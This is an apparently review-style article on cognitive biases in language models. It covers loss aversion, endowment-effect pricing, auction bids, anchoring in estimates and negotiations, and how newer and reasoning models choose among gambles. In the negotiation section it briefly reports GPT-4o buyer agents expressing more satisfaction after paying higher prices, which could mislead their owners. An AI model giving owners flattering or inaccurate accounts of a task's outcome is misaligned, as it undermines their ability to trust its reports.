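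The fit, as Liu and colleagues describe it, also matches certainty equivalents, which are in dollars, to the output of the value function, which is not. The correct procedure applies the value function to the certainty equivalent too, so λ cancels whenever all the outcomes are losses. Under the published formula λ remains, and a chooser with linear values who treats an even chance of losing $100 as equal to a sure loss of $50 would get λ = 1, however heavily it weighed losses against gains. If their calculation follows that formula, OLMo's λ estimates near 1 may show only that its certainty equivalents were close to the average payoffs.

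### Prospect theory can fit well when λ is near 1

Marks and Vollberg avoided several of these problems in experiments run in June 2026. They gave nine models gambles with amounts from £0.20 to £12. Each run had 90 choices: 30 mixed gambles that set a gain against a loss, 30 choices with only gains and 30 with only losses. They compared the models using estimates of λ from the mixed gambles alone.

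Six of the nine estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient, λ, lay between 1.02 and 1.08, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.19. The lowest and highest came from models whose choices hardly depended on the payoffs. GPT-4o-mini, at 0.88, took the gamble in 54% of the choices where the sure option was better on average. Llama 4 Maverick, at 1.59, took the gamble in 32% of choices where the gamble was better on average and 23% where it was worse. Maverick's λ also overstates its aversion to larger losses, because when gains and losses have different exponents, λ equals the ratio of the weight on losses to the weight on gains only at £1. At £10, Maverick's fitted ratio is about 1.16.

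A version of prospect theory nevertheless fitted best for eight of the nine models. This does not by itself show loss aversion, because prospect theory includes simpler theories as special cases, and any of its extra parameters, including those unrelated to losses, can improve the fit. With λ and the exponents set to 1, for example, the version used here reduces to choosing by average payoff.

For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, most of the improvement in fit came from allowing values to curve. Marks and Vollberg used a score that rewards accurate fit and penalises each extra parameter, with lower being better. Assuming that the model chose by average payoff gave a score of 2,055. Allowing values to curve lowered the score to 1,352, and adding λ lowered it only slightly more, to 1,292.

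Even the last 60 points may not reflect loss aversion. A theory with curvature but no λ assigns a value of zero to an even chance of winning or losing £5, so it predicts that a model will accept half the time. Most of the models usually declined gambles that were no better on average than the sure option, and a λ slightly above 1 reproduces that pattern. But a model might also decline an even bet because it offers no advantage.

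The study's second task shows that such a λ can be uninformative. The models decided whether to buy a stock whose price was equally likely to rise by one percentage or fall by another. In three sets of runs, they almost always bought when the possible rise was larger and never bought when the two were equal. The closest unequal amounts offered differed by about 11%, such as a rise of 10% against a fall of 9%. If value is linear in gains and losses, any λ from just above 1 to about 1.11 would produce essentially the same choices. The fitted value was 1.106, with a narrow confidence interval, but Marks and Vollberg rightly declined to interpret it.

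Kimi's estimate also depended on how much of the gambling task it could see at once. Its λ was 1.07 when it made each choice in a separate prompt, 1.18 when its earlier answers stayed in view, and 1.28 when all the gambles appeared in one list. GPT-5-nano's λ stayed between 1.01 and 1.04 in all three conditions. These figures come from all three types of choice, so part of Kimi's rise could reflect a change in consistency. Even Kimi's highest value is well below the human average.

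### Reported feelings about gains and losses

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how each win or loss would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. When the models rated one amount at a time, eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size about halfway to the bottom. Llama 3.1 70B was the exception, rating losses more intensely below about £2 and gains more intensely above it.

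This is the reverse of the asymmetry in people's choices, where losses weigh more than gains. It differs less from people's feelings, because people who did a similar rating task rated gains and losses as roughly equally intense.

The models' asymmetry also depended on how the ratings were collected. It disappeared when GPT-5-nano rated every gambling outcome in a single prompt, and Kimi, given the same kind of prompt, rated losses slightly more intensely than gains. The ratings did not reliably explain choices better than the amounts of money did. How a model says a loss would feel is therefore a poor guide to how it will gamble.

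### Buying and selling prices

Another test of loss aversion compares the price people demand to sell an object with the price they would pay to buy it. The selling price is usually higher, a pattern called the endowment effect. The standard explanation is that owners are loss averse and see selling the object as a loss.

Tak and colleagues asked models to price small goods such as a plain coffee mug, a notebook and an umbrella. In one prompt, the model had just been given the item and named the lowest price it would accept. In another, it did not own the item and named the highest price it would pay. Qwen3-4B's selling price averaged $5.17 across the goods, and its buying price averaged $7.89. When given no emotional prompt, every model they tested named a higher price to buy than to sell, the reverse of what loss aversion predicts.

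They suspected that the models took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted. To test this, they told Qwen3-4B either that it wanted to be rid of the item or that the item was a gift and someone else had asked to buy it. The average selling price was $3.84 in the first case and $4.13 in the second. The difference is in the expected direction, but both prices are below the original selling price and far below $7.89. The suspected misunderstanding therefore cannot explain most of the reversal.

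Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to quote fair prices instead of pursuing their own interests. A simpler possibility is that the word "minimum" pulls answers below a typical shop price and "maximum" pulls them above it. Neither explanation requires the model to have a reference point.

The reversal is also poor evidence that models weigh gains more than losses. Qwen3-4B's selling price was about two-thirds of its buying price, yet it had a λ near 1 when it chose among gambles. If one stable λ applied to both tasks, its prices would have been about equal. An agent that negotiated with these prices could still lose money, since it would sell a mug for less than it would pay to buy it back.

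### Bids in auctions

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the prize is worth to you. If you bid more, you may pay more than it is worth to you, and if you bid less, you may miss a profitable purchase without reducing the price you pay if you win.

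All four models bid too little on average for prizes worth between $0 and $49. Claude underbid by $0.50, Gemini by $1.60, GPT-4o by $3.30 and Gemma by $5.30.

Loss aversion could produce this pattern. A bidder who counted the prize as a gain and the payment as a separate loss would bid the prize's value divided by λ. With λ = 2.25, it would bid $12 for a prize worth $27. No model's bids fell nearly that far below the prize's value. The average prize was worth about $24.50, so even Gemma's shortfall corresponds to a λ of only about 1.3.

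A misunderstanding of the rules explains the bids better. Before bidding, each model wrote a short plan, and the most common plan was to bid just below the prize's value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but in this auction they didn't.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the auction with a rising price, asking each model at every step whether to stay in or leave. The same rule determines the winner and the payment, so a loss-averse bidder should fall short of the prize's value by about as much as in the sealed version. Instead, Gemma's average shortfall dropped from $5.30 to $0.30, and the other three models also came closer to the prize's value. Stating in the prompt that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays, also reduced the average error in sealed bids, counting both high and low bids, from $3.20 to $1.95.

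They also tried prompts based on prospect theory, including one with an endowment frame. The endowment prompt initially seemed to make bids worse, but the effect was no longer significant after correction for the number of prompts tested. A prompt that told the models to be risk averse had a clearer effect, raising the average error from $3.20 to $4.71.

### Loss wording without loss aversion

Wording about losses can change a model's choices even if the model does not weigh losses more than gains. In the clearest case, gain and loss wording strongly affected GPT-4o-mini's choices in the disease-style scenarios and its advice about single risky steps, yet its λ in the mixed gambles was 0.88. That estimate is imprecise because the model responded weakly to payoffs, but it provides no evidence of the extra weight that people give to losses.

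Tak and colleagues' experiments with fear suggest how this can happen. When they told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it refused every gamble in the grid, including those with a possible gain of $14 and a possible loss of $5. Its refusals no longer depended on the amounts, so the researchers could not calculate λ. When they instead induced fear by altering the model's internal activity, it behaved as if it required a fixed extra gain before accepting any possible loss. This change appears in the constant β₀, not in λ.

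Alarming words could also make an agent more reluctant to gamble at all, without changing how it weighs gains against losses. An agent with a λ near 1, measured with plain sums of money, may therefore still choose inconsistently when someone else writes the description.

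## Anchoring in numerical estimates and in price negotiations

Early anchoring experiments on language models gave contradictory results. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, found no anchoring effect in GPT-3. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found a consistent effect in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The two studies also used different numbers in their prompts, so the difference in models may not fully explain the disagreement.

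Shaki and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the length of a random string of 40 to 60 symbols. They chose this task because GPT-3 could estimate the length but not give it exactly, which left room for an anchor to affect the answer. The prompt was a few lines of computer code. The first line set a variable to an unrelated number, either from 10 to 29 or from 71 to 90, and the last line asked for the length of the string. GPT-3's average answer was 41.5 after a small number and 41.3 after a large one. In another version, the first line contained a short or long string with its correct length. The average was 45.8 after the short string and 42.0 after the long one, so the estimates moved away from the anchor.

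The researchers recorded only the most probable answer to each prompt, which can hide small shifts in the probabilities of the other answers. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) avoids this problem in its repeat of the wheel-of-fortune question about the United Nations by averaging over the probabilities of many possible answers.

Lou and Sun took 62 questions from a game in which people forecast things such as share prices and the weather. In one, the model had to predict the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and then another player's forecast of either 60°F or 76°F. Other questions supplied last week's lowest or highest share price. The first hint was useful on 54 of the questions, including the Ottawa one. Three models answered each of those 54 questions 30 times under each condition, and their average answers moved in the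 direction of the second hint in 151 of 162 comparisons. Nine of the 11 exceptions came from GPT-3.5. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who answered the same questions.

Last week's highest price is evidence about next week's price, so a sensible forecaster would also use it, whereas the unrelated variable in the code gave GPT-3 no useful information. In the other eight questions, the first hint was unhelpful. For example, one question gave a forum's subscriber count and asked how many votes a post would get. Answers to these eight questions varied a lot between runs and moved with the second hint in only 9 of 24 comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 uses relevant numbers, but gives little evidence that arbitrary numbers influence its answers.

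Forecasts from other players had the strongest effect. On two of the 12 questions that included them, each model's average answers under the two forecasts differed by exactly as much as the forecasts did, for both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Asking the models to reason step by step, reconsider or ignore the forecast did not reliably reduce the effect. Following a forecast after being told to ignore it is harder to defend as sensible use of evidence. On one question with forecasts 8 units apart, each model's answers were still exactly 8 units apart after that instruction.

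Showing both forecasts at once worked better, much as stating both probabilities reduced framing effects. On eight of the 12 questions, the forecasts lay on either side of GPT-4's original answer, and the model returned to roughly that answer. On the other four, its answers stayed far from its original ones.

### Knowledge and confidence

A simple model shows when an anchor should matter. Suppose that an answer is a weighted average:

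answer = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × anchor

If w is the same for high and low anchors, the anchoring index equals w. A careful estimator would set

w = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (anchor's error)²]

where each error is the typical distance from the truth. For a well-known fact, w is close to 0. For a quantity the estimator knows nothing about, w is close to 1, provided that the anchor is a reasonable guess. For a random number like the one from the wheel of fortune, w should be 0 however uncertain the estimator is.

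Results for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, match the first two cases. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a median index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. The human figure is about 0.49. Telling the model it was taking an anchoring test slightly raised the index on the invented quantities.

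Repeating the anchor is not clearly a mistake when the quantity is invented and the prompt offers no other number. People in anchoring tests usually know something about the quantity and rely partly on the anchor. The experiment covered only the two extremes of knowledge, so it does not show how the model behaves with partial knowledge.

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, used irrelevant numbers as anchors, for which w should always be 0. They tested several versions of Llama and Qwen models and found that the less confident a model was, the more the anchors moved its answers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), a study of the circuits that carry anchors, notes that confident models resisted anchors as well when they were wrong as when they were right, and that low-confidence models remained susceptible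 even when accurate. Owusu and Feldman also found that post-training, the training models receive after learning to predict text, changed how closely susceptibility followed confidence.

An index of 0 may reflect only a model's confidence in its answer, so it does not show that the answer is correct or that the model reasons well about irrelevant numbers. The same model could be easy to anchor on the price of an unfamiliar product or a second-hand item with no standard price.

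Consistent answers don't prove that a model resists anchoring. In 78 of Lou and Sun's 108 tests, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave practically the same answer in all 30 runs when given only the first hint, but a second hint changed their answers. The models may have been repeating the first hint, with little knowledge to draw on.

### A hundred questions written to test anchoring

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of results on estimates. The researchers wrote a few example questions and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generate more. Human annotators discarded questions whose answers they could not check or that models were likely to have memorised, then looked up the true values for the rest. They sent corrections back to DeepSeek-R1 and repeated this until they had 100 questions.

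Sixty questions followed the two-step method of the 1974 wheel experiment. For example, a model first said whether avocado farming uses more or less than 3.65 billion cubic metres of water a year, then gave its own estimate. The high-anchor version used 10.85 billion instead. The true value was 6.9 billion. Some questions asked for a judgement instead of a fact, such as a reasonable price for a cinema ticket. Each model answered 100 times with each anchor, except Qwen3, which answered 30 times. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the index was above 0.4.

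The other 40 questions came after an irrelevant statement. In one prompt, a statement that there were 939 socks in a drawer came before a question about how many billion trees grow in the Amazon rainforest. A question counted as anchored if the statement significantly changed the answers and the average change was above 20%.

| Model | Index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored (%) | Questions anchored by an irrelevant number (%) |
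|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 58.6 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63.0 | 34.2 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.39 | 38.5 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33.3 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 31.7 | 15.0 |

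Huang and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual human range for the anchoring index. Six of the 11 models fall in or above that range, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, have the lowest indices. However, DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 19 of the 60 two-step questions and Qwen3 on 20, only slightly fewer than GPT-4o's 22. DeepSeek-R1 was also anchored by irrelevant numbers slightly more often than GPT-4o.

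Both measures probably overstate anchoring. The researchers ignored the sign of the index, so an answer that moved away from the anchor counted the same as one that moved towards it. The reversed effect in GPT-3 would therefore have counted as a small positive one. The measure for irrelevant numbers also ignores direction, and random variation between runs adds to it. A statement about socks might also change an answer because it makes the prompt odd, regardless of the number in it. Comparing answers given after a high and a low number of socks would have tested this.

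### Tracing the anchor and trying to remove it

To find where anchoring happens, Huang and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity on ten questions on which it had been anchored. They ran each prompt normally and saved the activity. They then added noise to selected words, such as the anchor or the subject of the question, which changed the predicted answer. Then they ran the noisy prompt again but restored the saved activity for one word at one of the model's 32 layers. The closer this brought the prediction to the original, the more that word mattered at that layer.

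The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered, though generally no more than the subject of the question. The model's own first answer, "higher" or "lower", had hardly any effect. The influence of the anchor words appeared only before the middle layers. Huang and colleagues therefore describe anchoring as shallow, meaning that it is an early association between nearby words that further reasoning can weaken. Consistent with this, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its written reasoning on questions where it was not anchored.

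The layer results fit another explanation equally well. Restoring a word at the first layer practically removes the noise from it, so any word that affects the answer will appear important there. Its influence may fade by the middle layers because later words already carry its information, so the anchor could still shape the answer in the final layers. The method also measures how much each word affects the whole prediction, not just how far a high or low anchor shifts it.

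Huang and colleagues then tried seven remedies on two small models. The table shows the percentage of questions that were still anchored.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B, two-step | Llama 3.1 8B, irrelevant number | Qwen2.5 7B, two-step | Qwen2.5 7B, irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Instruction to think carefully | 38.3 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Relevant background fact | 43.3 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
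| Second attempt at the answer | 36.7 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Further training on unanchored answers | 38.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 27.5 |
| Discounting predictions from lower early layers | 36.7 | 38.9 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Discounting predictions from higher early layers | 38.3 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Setting its own criteria first | 19.0 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |

In the last remedy, the model was asked how it would judge the question without a reference value, had up to 128 tokens (words or word fragments) to reason, and then gave a final answer. This halved the anchored share of two-step questions for Llama and reduced it for Qwen. But with irrelevant numbers the share rose for both models, so the remedy did not work in general.

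Background facts may have backfired because they often contain numbers too. The fact added to a question about plastic waste, for example, was that the UK has about 27.8 million households. Further training was the only remedy that reduced the effect of irrelevant numbers in both models. The published figures understate this reduction because the researchers kept the original results for the questions used in training.

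### Opening offers and final prices

The opening offer in a negotiation can act as an anchor. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to repeat an experiment from NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games for language models. Each model played 100 games against itself. The computer drew the seller's cost at random from 20 to 40 and the most the buyer would pay from 60 to 80, so a deal was always possible. Neither side knew the other's figure, and the seller made the first offer.

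Ríos and colleagues rescaled each price so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 was the buyer's limit:

rescaled price = (price − seller's cost) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost)

They then measured how closely the ranking of games by opening offer matched the ranking by final price. This rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. It stayed at or above 0.71 when they changed the temperature. They conclude that better reasoning has not removed anchoring.

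However, the rescaling can produce such figures on its own. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every final price is a random number from 40 to 50, unrelated to the costs, the limits or anything said in the game. When the seller's cost is 20 and the buyer's limit is 60, an opening of 50 becomes 0.75 and a final price of 45 becomes 0.63. With a cost of 40 and a limit of 80, the same two prices become 0.25 and 0.13. The rescaled prices rise and fall together because they are calculated from the same cost and limit. Over many games the correlation would be about 0.8, and if final prices ranged only from 44 to 50 it would be about 0.9.

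This example is close to what the models did. Their opening offers clustered at round numbers, especially 50, whatever the seller's cost. Ríos and colleagues call this semantic anchoring, though a habit of choosing round numbers would explain it as well. The correlations therefore do not establish that a higher opening offer led to a higher price. Correlating the original prices would remove the rescaling problem, but sellers with higher costs might still open higher and hold out for more.

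### Sellers told to open high

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had agents negotiate over 161 items from the classified-advertising site Craigslist, twice under each of three conditions. In the first, the seller had no special instructions. In the second, its prompt told it to open above its target price. In the third, the seller had the same instruction and the buyer was told about it.

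They scored each deal from the buyer's side. A deal scored 1 if the buyer paid its target price and 0 if it paid the highest price it should accept. A change of 0.4 on this scale equals 28% of the gap between the two sides' target prices. GPT-4o was the seller for the first two buyers below, and Qwen2.5 32B was the seller for the other two.

| Buyer | No special instructions | Seller told to open high | Buyer also warned |
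|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| o1, reasoning | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| QwQ 32B, reasoning | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Every buyer did worse when the seller opened high. QwQ, which Alibaba developed from Qwen2.5, lost 0.26 on average, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5. Only this comparison supports the finding that reasoning protects buyers who have not been warned, because o1 lost slightly more than GPT-4o (0.40 compared with 0.38). o1 got a better price than GPT-4o under every condition, so it negotiated better but was no less sensitive to a high opening price. A warning eliminated QwQ's loss and halved o1's. It also halved the loss of Qwen2.5, which does not reason at length.

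These results are compatible with those from NegotiationArena. A reasoning model can lose less than another model and still lose something, as QwQ did. Takenami and colleagues compared how different buyers responded when the same seller model opened high. Ríos and colleagues also had different models bargain with each other, but tested for anchoring only in games that a model played against itself.

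The instruction to open high may also have made sellers tougher in later rounds. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller without the instruction opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. With the instruction, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The opening price rose by $200, but the final price rose by $300. Under the weighted-average model above, an answer can't move by more than the anchor does, so something else must have contributed.

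In 32 of 50 negotiations that the researchers read closely, GPT-4o buyers reported more satisfaction after paying the higher price, perhaps because they had negotiated a larger discount from the opening offer. An owner who asks such an agent how the negotiation went may therefore get a misleading answer.

### Openings that reveal what the buyer needs

An opening offer can predict the outcome without influencing it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes a setting in which a shop and a supplier negotiate the number of units the shop will buy and the total price. Only the shop knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. Each unit costs the supplier $30, and the shop sells it for $60. At these prices, the two sides earn the most together when the shop buys the average demand.

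When buyers opened, high-demand buyers asked for 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers for 41.6. The correlation between opening and final terms was 0.91 for quantity and 0.86 for payment. Two perfectly rational negotiators could produce correlations this high, since both the request and the best deal depend on demand. Sellers, who don't know the demand, opened at 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two levels. How well an opening offer can predict the final terms therefore depends on which side makes it and what that side knows.

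The division of profit between the two sides is more informative. Liang and Xu had the buyer open in half of the games and the seller in the rest. If a self-serving opening offer pulls the final deal towards it, buyers should do better when they open. Across nine models, buyers took 54.1% of the profit when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. This small difference is evidence against a large general advantage from opening, although moderate opening offers would also produce one.

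Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82% to 92% of the profit in its first offers. Against the leading models from OpenAI and Alibaba, it ended up with 67% of the profit as a buyer and 48% as a seller, the highest shares of the three models in both roles. Its aggressive first offers may have helped, but it also conceded less, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of those offers.

### Separating an anchor from useful information

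Even if a higher opening offer causes a higher final price, that effect alone does not show that the buyer is acting irrationally. A buyer who does not know the seller's cost can reasonably treat a high asking price as a sign that the cost is high.

An experiment could separate anchoring from inference about the seller's cost by drawing the opening price at random and telling the buyer so, or by telling the buyer the true cost. The opening would carry no more information than the wheel of fortune. The seller would also need to follow a fixed script after the opening, so that a seller who opened high did not concede less later. A simpler alternative to the script is to measure only the buyer's first counteroffer, before the seller can respond. Any remaining difference in how buyers respond to high and low openings would be anchoring in the strict sense.

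Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, come close to the first half of this design. They set the seller's opening price for a camera at $550 or $520 themselves, so the seller's own choice of opening could not create the link. They also ran a version in which the buyer opened. The average final prices were:

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
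|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Dividing each difference in final price by the $30 difference in opening price gives anchoring indices of about 0.42, 0.49 and 0.18. The first two are within the usual human range. Opening first helped two of the buyers, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more when it opened than when the seller did. The experiment used old models and a single product. The buyers also could not know that the experimenters had chosen the opening price, so they could have taken it as a clue to the seller's cost.

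The warned buyers in Takenami and colleagues' experiment come closest to the second half of the design. They were told that the seller was inflating its opening offer as a tactic, which gave them good reason to discount it, but not by how much. QwQ paid no more than it did when sellers had no special instructions. GPT-4o's loss fell only from 0.38 to 0.32. Tougher bargaining by the seller could explain part of the remaining loss, but treating the opening offer as honest information about the seller's cost is a poor explanation.

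## Whether newer models and reasoning models still show the effects

Many of the models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and most answered without reasoning at length. Studies published in 2026 compare such models with newer ones and with reasoning models, but their findings conflict on whether models' choices are becoming more or less like people's.

### Gambles with a better option

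Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same three pairs of gambles:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

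The loss versions presented the same amounts as losses, so the option that had the better average now had the worse one. Each model answered every prompt 10 times, with the options in both orders.

The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much as a payoff maximiser would, always or nearly always taking the option with the higher average payoff. Their choices correlated with a payoff maximiser's at 0.86 to 1, compared with below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. The figure for people is low partly because Ge and colleagues picked gambles that bring out people's departures from payoff maximising. In one pair of choices, for example, prospect theory predicts that people will take a sure gain over a gamble but gamble to avoid a sure loss. A payoff maximiser would gamble in the first case and accept the sure loss in the second.

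Ge and colleagues also report that gain and loss versions barely affected the reasoning models, and that conversational models were more sensitive to the difference than people were. Their measure, frame consistency, is

1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

where p is the share of answers choosing a given option in each version. It gives surprising scores to some simple choosers facing the second pair:

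| Chooser | Gambles in the gain version | Gambles in the loss version | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the better average payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Takes the sure gain, gambles on the loss | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The second chooser shows the typical human reversal and still gets a perfect score. Tversky and Kahneman's students, whose framing gap was 50 points, would score 0.94. A cautious chooser who never changes their choice gets the lowest possible score, and so does a model that always picks the first option. Since the order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models, picking the first option could account for some of their low scores. The measure therefore can't show that people resist framing better than conversational models.

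The two versions also describe different outcomes, winning 5,000 and losing 5,000, so the experiment tests how models treat gains and losses and only indirectly tests wording. Its best evidence is the reasoning models' agreement with the payoff maximiser. It provides no estimate of loss aversion, because no gamble combined a possible gain with a possible loss. When Ge and colleagues fitted the standard version of prospect theory anyway, GPT-5.1's loss-aversion parameter, λ, came out at 1,000, the highest value they allowed.

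### Odds that a model has to work out

Agents often have to infer odds from past prices, reviews or the results of earlier attempts. To imitate this, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. They call the resulting change in choices the description–history gap.

Every leading model moved away from payoff maximisation when given a history. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. People given a history moved closer to payoff maximisation.

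A history takes more work to use than a percentage, because the model has to count the outcomes before it can calculate. A model that must reply with a single letter has little room to do this. The length of the list is a less likely cause, since many models came closer to the benchmark with 100 payoffs than with 20. Short histories can also mislead. In the first pair, the two options' expected payoffs differ by 0.36, but chance alone would typically separate the averages of two 20-payoff histories by about 12. If the benchmark uses the true odds, some apparent mistakes may be sensible responses to an unlucky sample.

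Most of the smaller reasoning models with downloadable weights had large description–history gaps, even though they were good at maximising payoffs when the odds were stated. Good results on stated odds may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will choose when it learns the odds from a record of past trades.

### What separates the two kinds of model

Downloadable models allow a closer comparison, because developers often release a conversational and a reasoning version of the same model. Ge and colleagues compared such pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family. Unlike their conversational counterparts, the versions trained in mathematical reasoning consistently behaved like payoff maximisers when the odds were stated.

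Qwen2.5-7B's conversational version made fairly consistent choices about gains (a fitted consistency parameter of 57) but practically random ones about losses (0.01). The mathematical version was much more consistent about both (1,000 and 403). Model size also mattered, but some small reasoning models came closer to maximising payoffs than much larger conversational ones.

Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference. But the paired versions also differ in how they answer, since the reasoning versions usually work through a problem before choosing. Olmo 3's training history suggests that this matters. Its conversational 7B version started as a copy of the reasoning version, taken after the first stage of fine-tuning, so it had already received some of the same training, but it still fell into the conversational group. Later stages of training made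 no systematic difference to either version.

Asking for an explanation was a weak substitute. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models towards payoff maximisation, but asking for a mathematical one often partly reversed that shift. The prompts asked for a letter "plus" an explanation, so some models may have chosen first and justified the choice afterwards.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

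Newer models without a built-in reasoning mode have also moved towards choosing by average payoff. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tested 15 OpenAI models from five generations. Each model chose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, worth 10 tokens on average. The tokens had no stated use.

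Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. GPT-5.6's figure is almost exactly that of a payoff maximiser that always breaks ties in favour of the sure amount. A maximiser of this kind gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens and takes the sure amount when it is 10, so its estimated switching point is halfway between, at 9.5.

The smaller models approached neutrality less steadily. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, had a certainty equivalent of 7.06, lower than that of the smallest first-generation model. By GPT-5.6, all three model sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

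Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models give steadier answers because they calculate the average payoff and act on it. Older models came closer to neutrality when the prompt asked them to explain their thinking first or displayed all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. When older models passed up the better average, most had still calculated it, usually correctly, but gave more weight to something in the scenario, so inability to do the arithmetic wasn't the main problem. GPT-5.6 more often ignored the scenario. It never discussed it in 93% of the answers that took the better average, compared with 35% for GPT-4o.

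Ignoring the story should make a model harder to sway with emotive wording, but it could also make the model ignore facts that matter. One scenario had the model choose for a teachers' pension fund between an investment with a certain return and one equally likely to return 12% or 2% a year. A fund that owes fixed pensions has good reason to accept a lower average return in exchange for certainty. This was the only one of 21 situations that clearly moved GPT-5.6 away from its usual behaviour. GPT-4o had changed its behaviour in 10.

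Newer models don't maximise average payoff at every scale either. In a separate test with dollar amounts, GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral about a gamble worth $10 on average, but it would give up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid a gamble worth $10 million on average. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up 10% for the smaller gamble and 24% for the larger one. Being more cautious about larger sums isn't inconsistent, and it doesn't require a reference point.

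### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 didn't follow the trend. Mikaelson and colleagues measured how far its certainty equivalent, and those of three other recent models, moved when they changed details that should not matter. They left each model's reasoning at its default setting. All figures are in tokens, and a higher number means a less stable model:

| Change | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
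|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (spread across repeated runs) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Rephrasing the prompt | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Adding a sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

These figures mean that Opus 5 is less stable than the others, although one sentence in the paper describes it as much more stable. The figures for rephrasing and added sentences cover only the most consistent 80% of the variants, so a few prompts may have changed the answer even where the figure is zero.

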